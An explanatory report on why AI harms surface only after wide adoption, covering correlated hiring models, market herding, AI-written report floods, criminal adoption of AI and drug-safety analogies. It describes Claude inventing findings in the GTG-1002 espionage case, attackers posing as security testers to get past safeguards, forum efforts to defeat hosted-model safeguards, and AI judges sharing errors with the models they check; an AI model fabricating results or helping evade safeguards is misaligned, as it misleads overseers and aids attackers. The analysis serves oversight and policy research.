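Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring. Twenty firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had judged independently, (3/4)²⁰ of applicants, or about 0.3%, would have got no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. In both cases, an auditor visiting any one firm would see it interview a quarter of its applicants.

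Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and human recruiters also agree with one another about weak applications, so independent judgement sets an unrealistically low baseline. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) makes a more useful comparison, between ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a raw model to follow instructions and give better answers. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates whose names and graduation dates signalled race, sex and age. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after post-training. It ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because post-training had made eight of the ten models less favourable to older people.

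Post-training also made the models better at matching skills to jobs, so an employer testing one of them would see a real improvement. Bone and colleagues conclude that testing models one at a time is not enough. Their test covered only fairly small open models and American graduate jobs, and neither team followed real applicants, so nobody yet knows how many people this shuts out of work.

Theoretical and simulated results also differ on who loses. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it makes each decision more accurate, because every firm overlooks the same talented applicants. But in a simulation by Kim and colleagues, where firms filled a fixed number of vacancies, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the favourites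 received many offers and could choose among them. That average leaves out people who found no job, but the result is a reason not to treat every kind of uniformity as harmful.

Shared errors also weaken the popular safeguard of having one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A company that monitors one AI system with another could miss the same mistakes at every site at once.

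### Automated behaviour in financial markets

A famous case of this kind comes from finance. In the 1980s, many large American investors used portfolio insurance, a computerised rule for selling as prices fell to limit losses. The rule makes sense for one investor, whose sales hardly move the market. On 19 October 1987, many investors following such rules sold into the same falling market, and the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. Economists still argue about how much of the fall the rule caused, and a trial with a single pension fund could not have settled the question in advance.

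AI could have a similar effect if many trading systems learn similar strategies. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* described how firms using advanced AI might take increasingly correlated positions and then act alike under stress, amplifying the shock. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, had listed market correlations and dependence on a few suppliers among the main AI-related vulnerabilities.

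In finance, these harms are still a forecast. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core trading, lending or insurance decisions, partly because firms thought such systems too unpredictable. The committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, expected the danger to grow, "potentially rapidly". By November it still thought firms made limited use of agents in their most important functions, according to Business Quarter. But it warned that agents could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended.

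The March record also describes similar behaviour that the committee did not link to AI. A few heavily indebted hedge funds held much the same positions in government bonds. When war broke out in the Middle East, some of them sold, and hedge funds as a group cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%. The committee thought this had amplified the rise in British yields. Markets coped, and the Bank could see the positions because it already monitored that borrowing, but it has no comparable measure of how similar firms' AI systems are.

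Years of calm markets would give regulators almost no information about the risk of trading agents all selling at once, because agents that react differently to ordinary news may still sell together on an extraordinary day. Firms' own caution may not prevent this either. The committee pointed out that a firm deciding whether to deploy agents may ignore harms to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market swings.

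### Institutions that cannot keep up with cheap text

Many institutions rely on the effort of writing to limit what people send them. AI removes that effort for the sender but doesn't reduce the reader's work. Curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI text and only about 5% had described a real flaw. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. If three people spent an hour each on every report, the team spent about 60 hours for each real flaw. Curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

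Other institutions show parts of the same pattern. LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 job applications a minute in mid-2025, 45% more than a year earlier, according to the New York Times. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued several hundred court cases in which someone had relied on material invented by AI. In academic peer review, reviewers have started to use AI as well. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for a large machine-learning conference, ICLR, in 2025. Growth in applications or filings does not prove that AI caused it, and Pangram has an interest in a high figure. The curl team's evidence is more direct because the team read its reports one by one.

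An early trial gives little warning because of how queues behave. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week and receives 50. Anyone who adopts AI then sends four times as many reports as before. If reports arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to check, standard queueing theory gives these averages.

| Senders using AI | Reports per week | Average time until the team finishes a report |
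|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 3 hours |
| 2% | 53 | 4 hours |
| 22% | 83 | 10 hours |
| 30% | 95 | 34 hours |
| 33% | 99.5 | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 125 | No limit: the backlog grows by 25 reports a week |

As adoption rose from 2% to 22%, the team would notice a slightly busier office. A rise from 30% to 33% would then make the wait ten times as long. Accurate reports would fill the queue just as fast as worthless ones.

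### Gains at other people's expense

A trial normally compares people who use a tool with people who do not, on the assumption that the first group does not affect the second. That assumption fails when the two groups compete. If 200 applicants compete for 100 jobs, each has a 50% chance. If 20 of them start using an AI tool that raises their chance to 70%, they take 14 jobs. The other 180 compete for the remaining 86, and their chance falls to 48%. A trial would measure a gain of 22 percentage points, but once everybody uses the tool, each applicant's chance is 50% again.

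Economists have measured such displacement by varying the share of people who receive help. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied job-search assistance for educated young people in France. They randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to offer the assistance to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of those eligible, then chose the recipients at random. After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than others in the same area. Part of that gain came from reducing the job prospects of those without help, and the programme brought very little net benefit.

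AI-written applications may also have made it harder for employers to identify good workers. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert examined Freelancer.com, where workers bid for jobs with written proposals. Employers used to favour carefully tailored proposals, which took effort and so indicated a serious candidate. After language models arrived, that preference faded. Using a model of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that without this signal the most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This harm would have been hard to see when only a few people used chatbots, because they simply had better proposals. The payroll comparisons of young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs also miss any effect that spreads to both groups.

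### Does slow adoption give enough time?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take long enough for institutions to adapt. The Census series gives their view some support. At its recent pace of half a point a month, adoption would take nearly five years to rise from 22% to 50%. A harm that grows with the square of adoption would increase about fivefold over that period. Officials tracking the harm could see it growing and would have several years to act, which may be enough.

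The argument depends on harm rising smoothly with adoption, but in several of the cases above it does not. In the queue, the warning comes only a few percentage points of adoption before it is too late. In a market, adoption could rise for ten years without any sign of harm, and the harm would first appear when every large firm already depended on its agents. In the timing condition, detection (*D*) would then take longer than entrenchment (*L*), however slowly the technology spread.

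The danger can also grow while adoption figures stay the same. If several employers that already screen applicants with AI switch to the same new model, their decisions become more alike but the Census figure doesn't change. A supplier can cause this overnight with an update. British MPs have asked the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers as critical to the financial system, which would bring them under direct oversight, but as of April 2026 it had designated none.

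Widespread adoption is also harder to reverse, because no single user can do it. Applicants who give up AI while their rivals keep it only put themselves at a disadvantage, and a bank that slows its AI agents may be the last to sell. Slow adoption helps most when a few adopters can reverse course on their own, but in these cases all of them would have to act together.

### What can be learned before wide use

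Regulators can test for these harms before the market reaches a threshold. To look for shared errors, they could send identical applications through every widely used screening product and count the people whom all of them reject. Bone and colleagues ran their final tests in about 24 hours on a single graphics chip. New York City already requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied the correlations between firms. To measure displacement, an agency that subsidises an AI tool could copy the French design and vary the share of users from town to town.

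Simulations can test levels of AI adoption that do not exist yet. In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are studying AI agents as portfolio managers in artificial markets. But a simulation's results can depend on the type of agent used. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a 2026 paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that simulated a run on an investment fund. Agents that had learned by trial and error tended to move together, and sometimes rushed to withdraw without good reason. Agents built on language models reasoned more calmly, but their predictions of what the others would do varied, which led to partial and less predictable withdrawals. A regulator who simulated only one type would prepare for the wrong crisis if firms adopted the other. Real traders would also change their strategies once they saw how the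 agents behaved.

Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, in which firms show how they would cope with an imagined shock, and accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge. She agreed that stress tests are valuable, but described adding AI scenarios to the Bank's wider tests. A scenario can reveal a weak firm even if nobody knows how likely the shock is. It reveals less about herding if each firm works out its response separately, because the danger comes from how the responses interact.

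Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose another kind of rehearsal in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They call a market of interacting agents a "sandbox economy" and distinguish markets sealed off from the human economy from those open to it. People could observe dense trading between agents in a sealed market at little risk to anyone outside. They expect a large and very open market to emerge by default.

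Sectors that adopt AI early can provide evidence of these harms if someone studies the whole sector. If half the firms in one trade use negotiating agents, agents face each other in a quarter of that trade's dealings, even if the national adoption rate is only 2%. Software maintainers were flooded early with reports that took little effort to produce, and they could have warned courts and journals. But a sector's experience applies to others only if they share its weakness. Curl could remove the incentive for such reports by ending its payments, but a court cannot easily stop accepting claims.

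Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote in September 2026 that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" should come before regulation, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. One such point is a circuit breaker, which stops trading across a market when something goes badly wrong. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the Bank is considering one for faulty AI models. Falling prices would trigger the breaker, so officials would not need to know in advance at what level of adoption herding begins. If they set the trigger too low, they would sometimes halt a healthy market for a while, but they could raise it the next day.

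## How criminals learn to use AI, and why the harm lags

Criminals also adopt AI gradually, and no census measures how far they have got. In the first months after a release, a regulator mostly sees people trying the model out. The same model can do much more harm later, once offenders have found a profitable scheme, taught it to one another and obtained everything else the scheme needs.

### From experiment to cash

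Fraud with a cloned voice illustrates the steps. Somebody finds by experimenting that software can imitate a person convincingly, and others copy the idea. A seller then packages it as a service that buyers can use without technical skill. People specialise in finding victims, making the calls or supplying bank accounts. Finally, somebody has to cash out, turning the victims' payments into money that the police cannot easily trace.

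| Stage | What offenders gain | What they may still lack | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Proof that something works once | A way to earn money from it | Odd requests to a chatbot, boasts on forums |
| Imitation | More people who can repeat it | Reliable results | Tutorials and pleas for help |
| Packaging | Use without skill | Buyers who trust the seller | Advertisements and prices |
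| Specialisation | Scale | Stolen data and accomplices | Separate markets for each part of the crime |
| Cash-out | Money they can spend | Payment channels and people to move money | Victims' complaints, frozen accounts |

A scheme does little harm until its last missing input arrives, so early harm is a poor guide to what a model makes possible. If a scheme's five stages take 3, 6, 9, 6 and 12 months, a model that cuts the nine-month packaging stage to one month shortens the total only from 36 months to 28. But if offenders have already built the other stages for an older fraud, they could use the new model within weeks.

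*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how hacking tools went through similar steps. Buyers found the first tools hard to use, which created a second market in help with using them. Sellers then found it more profitable to do the work themselves and sell the result, which researchers call cybercrime-as-a-service. Many experiments by criminal start-ups fail, and the successful ones take a long time to mature, because these start-ups have few outside investors and face both the police and predatory rivals.

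*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) traces AI through these stages on Dread, an English-language dark web forum. It sorts about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from nine fraud communities, written between February 2018 and January 2026, into six stages from hacking tools to money laundering. About 72% of the 50,761 accounts took part in only one stage, and just 89 were active in all three later stages and at least one earlier one. A new technique therefore usually has to pass between groups of people before anyone earns money from it.

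Dread averaged 1.4 mentions of AI per month before ChatGPT's release and 29 per month afterwards. Of the 1,102 mentions, 1,064 came in the three early stages, where members discuss tools, stolen data and techniques. The first mention in the bank fraud community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the money laundering community came 27 months after it.

Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning the early stages could give. The evidence is thin, since the bank community mentioned AI three times and the laundering community five times. If three mentions fell at random in the 35 months after the release, the chance of none in the first 18 months would be about one in nine. Five random mentions would almost never all fall after the first 27 months, but several of the laundering community's mentions may have come from one conversation.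 Members may also use AI without mentioning it.

### Ransomware waited for a way to collect

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the first known case, in December 1989, someone mailed about 20,000 floppy disks to computer users and people interested in AIDS research. The disks contained a questionnaire about AIDS risk and a hidden program that later scrambled the computer's file names and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. British prosecutors charged an American biologist, Joseph Popp, but a court found him unfit to stand trial.

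The scheme had two weaknesses. The program contained everything experts needed to work out how to undo the damage, and payment by post was slow and gave the police an address.

In 1996, two cryptographers, Adam Young and Moti Yung, showed in theory how an attacker could overcome the first weakness. Public-key cryptography uses one key to lock data and another to unlock it. If the program carried only the locking key, studying it would no longer help the victim. Young and Yung also proposed countermeasures, but few people took the threat seriously. They later published an account of it, *The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware* (2017).

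Ransomware gangs returned in the mid-2000s. Some collected money through prepaid vouchers or premium-rate text messages, but the companies that handled these payments could cap or block them. Bitcoin, which started in January 2009, let victims anywhere pay a stranger without such a company. Its ledger is public, so investigators can often follow payments, but the ledger does not name the recipients. CryptoLocker, which began to spread in September 2013, combined strong encryption with payment in bitcoin. Estimates of what it earned before police broke up its network in mid-2014 range from about $3 million to $27 million.

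Specialists followed, and by the mid-2010s developers were renting out ransomware for a share of the takings. By 2019, gangs were also stealing files and threatening to publish them. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted more than $1 billion in ransom payments for 2023.

The crime became widespread 24 years after the first case and 17 years after the published design, but less than five years after bitcoin. A regulator who counted cases in 2005 might reasonably have thought the 1996 warning was exaggerated. Listing what extortionists still lacked, and watching for it to become available, would have been more useful.

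The case has a selection problem, because people remember the warnings that came true. Hughes and colleagues mention Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory that researchers demonstrated in the laboratory but ordinary criminals have largely ignored. Criminals have little reason to adopt a difficult technique while easier ones still make money. But today's criminals already have cryptocurrency, markets in stolen data and services for rent, so an AI technique that improves an existing crime would face fewer delays than ransomware did.

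### What official figures show, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that criminals could use language models for fraud, impersonation and malicious software. This forecast came from workshops in which experts explored how offenders might abuse ChatGPT. In its March 2025 assessment of organised crime, Europol judged that AI was making many crimes faster and easier to expand, but it did not count AI-enabled offences.

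The United States had no national count until April 2026, when the FBI published losses from AI-related scams for the first time, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The shares in the table are AI-related complaints divided by all complaints of the same type.

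| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | Reported AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Romance and false-relative scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million |
| Business email fraud | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million |
| Data breach | 60 | 1.5% | $4.3 million |
| Malware | 42 | 4.7% | $1.2 million |
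| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 |

These figures depend partly on what victims can notice. A victim may recognise a fake face or a cloned voice, but a company usually cannot tell whether criminals used AI to write the program that locked its files. The zero for ransomware is therefore weak evidence that ransomware gangs don't use AI. The FBI warns that even its total for all ransomware, $32 million, is artificially low, because it normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims report no loss.

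The FBI also infers too much from its figures. Investment fraud cost victims over $8 billion in total, against $632 million where they mentioned AI, and the FBI takes the gap to show that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Some surely do not, but the gap would look the same if most of the swindlers had used no AI. The $632 million could also include fraud that used no AI, since a victim of a bogus "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if the swindlers had only used the word in their advertising. The listed crime types account for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints. The figures cannot show a trend because there is no count for 2024, and a rise in 2026 could partly reflect victims' greater awareness of AI.

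In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues were fake. By 2025, criminals were also using cloned voices against ordinary families. Americans reported losing more than $5 million that year to "distress" scams, in which a caller may imitate a relative in trouble. Yet Hughes and colleagues found that members of open criminal forums were mostly speculating about video fraud against companies. The forums may have lagged behind professional groups, which rarely discuss their work in public.

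Extortion shows how crime can grow when a tool becomes easy to use. South Korean police recorded 150 to 180 sexual deepfake cases a year from 2021 to 2023, then about 1,200 in 2024, by which time automated services on Telegram could make such images for anybody. Public outrage and a police campaign that began in August 2024 also increased reporting, so offences probably rose less than recorded cases. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one offender had used Claude in attacks on at least 17 organisations, threatening to publish stolen data and sometimes demanding more than $500,000. By comparison, the average loss in AI-related extortion complaints to the FBI was under $1,700.

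The strongest evidence suggests that AI has not transformed malicious software so far. Hughes and colleagues examined 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums. Two of them read about 3,200 of the threads closely, and the team later extended the search to July 2026. In 2023, forum members were excited about chatbots sold as having no safeguards, but most people who tried them found them of little use. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of what everyone already had. No serious malware for sale on the forums contained a language model.

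However, a seller does not have to advertise the use of AI. Anthropic's August 2025 report also described a person with little skill who built ransomware with Claude's help and sold it for $400 to $1,200 a copy. A buyer would have had no reason to know that AI had helped write it.

From January 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw forum members adopt Claude widely for ordinary programming, at about the same time as legitimate companies did. Many then complained that they could not make money from their finished software. They still had to find customers or victims, and writing code had never been the main obstacle for most of them because criminals already shared ready-made programs.

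### The GTG-1002 campaign

The most prominent case of AI-assisted intrusion was an espionage operation that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic called the group responsible GTG-1002 and believed the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic reported that the group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The operators had presented the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

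Security researchers had complained that the report lacked technical details, and there were other reasons to doubt it. Anthropic sells AI for defence against such attacks. Soon after publication, it had to correct a claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. It also acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Hughes and colleagues, discussing what appears to be the same report, note that the group had automated its use of common, freely available tools without inventing new ones, and that a published rebuttal suggested a high rate of failure.

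The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. If AI performs nine-tenths of the actions but a person makes the five decisions that determine whether a break-in succeeds, a novice with the same software may get all five wrong. The case is reasonable evidence that a skilled group has automated much of its routine work, but weak evidence that unskilled people could do the same.

State-backed spies also skip the slowest part of the chain because they do not have to sell their tools, recruit people to move money or launder the proceeds. They can use a new model soon after its release, while a criminal with the same model may still be looking for a way to get paid. A regulator could treat state hacking as an early sign of what criminals may attempt later, but GTG-1002 does not show how much later.

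### Who gets caught

Careless offenders are easier to catch than skilled ones, so the cases a developer finds do not represent everyone misusing its model. If 900 careless people and 100 skilled ones misused a model, and the developer caught half of the careless and 5% of the skilled, it would find 450 careless offenders and five skilled ones. Skilled people would make up 10% of the misusers but about 1% of the cases the developer could report, even if they caused most of the harm.

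As offenders gain experience, they become harder to catch. Some learn to use a monitored model only for the harmless parts of a crime, such as designing a website, and others switch to models that no company monitors. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024, forum members grew frustrated with trying to defeat the safeguards of hosted models, because each method usually stopped working within days. Members turned to discussing open-weight models on private computers.

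The drawbacks of open models limit this bias by discouraging some offenders from leaving closed ones. Forum members regarded the open models they could run as slower, weaker and demanding on hardware. The operators of GTG-1002, presumably skilled enough to run their own model, stayed with Claude, and Anthropic caught them. But if AISI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models is right, an offender who switches loses only a few months of progress and gains privacy.

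Studies of forums have a similar bias. Anyone can join the forums in the Cambridge archive, so they provide little evidence about closed groups, and people with a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would normally produce some trade in tools or services, and they could not find any. That argument is fair for crimes that depend on a market, but less convincing for a gang that does everything itself.

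Investigators can also overestimate criminals' use of AI by searching specifically for it. When Hughes and colleagues had a language model pick out threads about AI-assisted programming, about 80% of its choices were relevant. They concluded that this sample alone would still have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common. A security company that publishes only its AI cases gives the same distorted impression, and has a commercial incentive to do so.

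### Old crime made cheaper

Hughes and colleagues found that AI mainly helped people who already had skills or ran highly automated schemes, such as spam websites and fake social media accounts, and they advise governments not to panic. Sundriyal and colleagues likewise saw no evidence that AI had transformed the later stages of fraud. FBI data give this view some support. Reported losses from internet crime rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. The two largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025, but AI-related losses would explain only about a fifth of the 2025 increase even if none of them would have happened without AI.

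Defenders learn too. Developers repair their safeguards, which has made some schemes too laborious to expand. The FBI estimates that an operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. Potential victims also become more careful. Romance scammers on the forums complained that people now suspect every stranger of being a chatbot, and some had gone back to slower, more personal deception.

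Yet an old crime can become much more common when it becomes cheaper to commit. Suppose one in 10,000 people approached by a fraudster loses $2,000, so each approach brings in 20 cents on average. If an approach takes 50 cents' worth of somebody's time, the scheme loses money. If AI cuts the cost to 5 cents, the fraudster earns 15 cents per approach and can profit from approaching people who weren't worth the time before. But if the extra approaches make people warier and only one in 40,000 loses the money, the profit disappears. Cheaper crime can therefore grow quickly and then level off, and the early growth does not show where it will stop.

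The two views differ more about future harm than present harm. Hughes and colleagues accept that a major innovation could still spread beyond its niche in future years. The old-crime view is partly good news for regulators, because existing laws, bank controls and police units already apply. But it also implies that AI may take effect quickly when the rest of a criminal business is already in place.

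### Signs that could come earlier

Complaints and arrests come at the end of the chain, while several signs appear before victims lose money.

| Sign | What would be a warning | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forum discussion | Questions give way to tutorials that others report using successfully | Members stop discussing a method once it is routine |
| Prices of services that get round safeguards | A sustained fall | Demand may have fallen, or buyers may fear being cheated |
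| Paid support, rentals and guarantees | Sellers stay in business and customers return | Many sellers are swindling other criminals |
| Recruitment of people to move money | A rise beyond what older frauds explain | The same people serve many kinds of crime |
| Attempts blocked by banks and identity checks | More attempts per thousand new accounts or payments | Better detection looks like more crime |

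Prices are a convenient measure because sellers publish them. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the price of illicit image services to judge how well some safeguards work. In 2023, one seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture and $75 for 90. If developers' safeguards improved, such sellers should be able to charge more. A price near zero would mean customers could make the images themselves, and the service might then vanish from the forums just as the harm became common.

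A decline in discussion is similarly ambiguous. Forum members discussed AI-written articles for spam websites intensively at first and then less and less, which Hughes and colleagues interpret as a sign that the method had become established. Sundriyal and colleagues found that posts about AI in Dread's stolen-data communities drew a median of eight comments, twice as many as other posts. In the hacking community, where AI was already a common topic, posts about it drew no more comments than usual. A regulator that counted only mentions could mistake a method's success for a loss of interest, so it would need a second measure, such as prices or blocked attempts.

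Sundriyal and colleagues recommend watching the communities where people learn techniques, especially the few members who connect them. The 8.8% of accounts active in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of everything posted. Police could follow that group over time at modest cost. They would have to weigh this against closing the forum, which would disrupt the trade but scatter the people they were watching.

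Some of the most useful signs of criminal AI use come from lawful business, because criminals mostly adapt products that legitimate companies have already made to work. Hughes and colleagues suggest that new criminal markets will probably emerge once ordinary firms succeed in automating whole tasks with AI agents. If the share of financial firms whose agents have broad autonomy rose rapidly, for example, police would have reason to look for criminal uses of the same tools before victims began to complain.

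## What medicines, chemicals and aircraft showed only after release

Drug regulators, factory inspectors and aviation authorities have all found serious hazards in products already in wide use. Some reacted within days of the decisive evidence, while others took most of a century. Comparing them helps to show when evidence from use arrives in time.

### Why drug trials miss some harms

A drug trial typically follows a few thousand people for months or a few years. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still, by the rule of three, be one in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million patients. Trials also tend to leave out people with several illnesses, who may later take the drug in large numbers. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* makes this point about rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx. Its trials included few patients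 with heart disease, but in Western Australia in 2000, 68.8% of older patients on arthritis medicines were also taking heart medicines.

Regulators therefore continue to collect evidence after approval. Under the American rule in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a manufacturer has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any serious and unexpected adverse event. It must report other adverse events every three months for three years, then yearly. It must report an event whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it, and it may deny that the report is an admission of fault. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to report. Under the AI incident laws in force, by contrast, the developer first judges whether an event meets a fairly narrow definition.

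Patients and doctors can also send reports. Before March 2026, when it began merging its seven databases for them, the FDA processed about 6 million reports a year on products from vaccines to animal food. The FDA warns that the reports in its drug database are incomplete, are sometimes duplicated and do not prove cause, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a reaction occurs. More than 90% of serious reactions go unreported, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

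Voluntary reports work best for unusual events that happen soon after a patient starts a new drug. Doctors rarely suspect the drug when a 74-year-old has a heart attack, even if the drug has caused thousands of heart attacks.

### How long the warnings took

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one safety withdrawal, new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label) or FDA safety announcement. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

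Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit, and among drugs approved close to the agency's deadline. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, so speed alone does not explain the pattern. Downing said in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) that the study could not show whether regulators were finding the "right number" of problems. A high count may mean that the drugs are dangerous or that regulators are attentive.

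Results also depend on which safety actions a study counts. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, at a median of 2.2 years. Most of these were ordinary additions to the warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count.

Harmful drugs are usually withdrawn long after the first warning. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reviewed cases worldwide. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first published report of a harmful reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal. Both delays were shorter for more recent drugs. Some of that improvement may not be real, because a drug launched five years before the review could not yet have shown a 20-year delay.

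### Vioxx

Vioxx was on sale for just over five years, and more than 80 million people took it. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that the agency had ignored repeated warnings about heart attacks (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). The table combines his account with dates from *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* and *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

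| Date | Evidence or decision |
|---|---|
| Before approval | A trial by the manufacturer, Merck, finds nearly seven times the heart attack risk at a low dose |
| 20 May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx, with no mention of heart attacks on the label |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives the VIGOR trial, in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller |
| February 2001 | The FDA prepares two reports on possible harm to the heart |
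| April 2002 | The label begins to mention the risk, but outside its "Warnings" section |
| August 2004 | Graham's study finds 3.7 times the risk of Celebrex, a rival drug, at high doses and 1.5 times at low doses |
| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx after the APPROVe trial finds a higher risk than with a placebo |

Detection (*D* in the timing condition) took about 13 months, because VIGOR already contained the sign of harm. Verification and decision (*V* and *P*) took another 51 months, about four-fifths of the drug's time on the market. VIGOR had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did no harm. A 2002 study found that naproxen had no effect on heart attacks, but the question was not settled until APPROVe.

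Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether ordinary medical records could have shown Vioxx's cardiovascular risk sooner. They found 3,218 British Vioxx users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. A significant link to the drug appeared after three years of sales when they compared these patients with similar users who had not fallen ill, and after two years when they compared each patient's recent use with the same patient's earlier use.

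May 2001, two years after the British launch, was almost a year after the FDA received VIGOR. Medical records would therefore not have raised the first alarm, but they could have answered the argument about naproxen more than three years before the withdrawal. The researchers also knew which drug and illness to examine, whereas a regulator who screened 1,000 harmless drug-illness pairs at the usual 5% threshold would get about 50 false alarms. The second method may also exaggerate the risk, because prescriptions were rising in the first years and patients were therefore more likely to have taken Vioxx recently than earlier, whatever its effects.

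There was an even earlier sign in hospital statistics. According to *The Tell-Tale Heart*, hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while Vioxx was on sale, and the increase began within eight months of its launch. Stays for three other conditions did not follow the same pattern. But a more sensitive blood test for heart attacks was coming into wider use in the same years, and nobody looking at the totals in early 2000 could have separated the drug's effect from the test's.

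Estimates of the harm vary widely. Graham's study, done with the health provider Kaiser Permanente, implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. When he applied the risks from the two Merck trials, he got 88,000 to 139,000. He thought 30 to 40% of these were fatal, which would be roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible worldwide total of 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events, which they reached by applying APPROVe's 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. That total is probably much too high, since many people took Vioxx only briefly and the researchers' own data showed no clear increase in the first three months of use.

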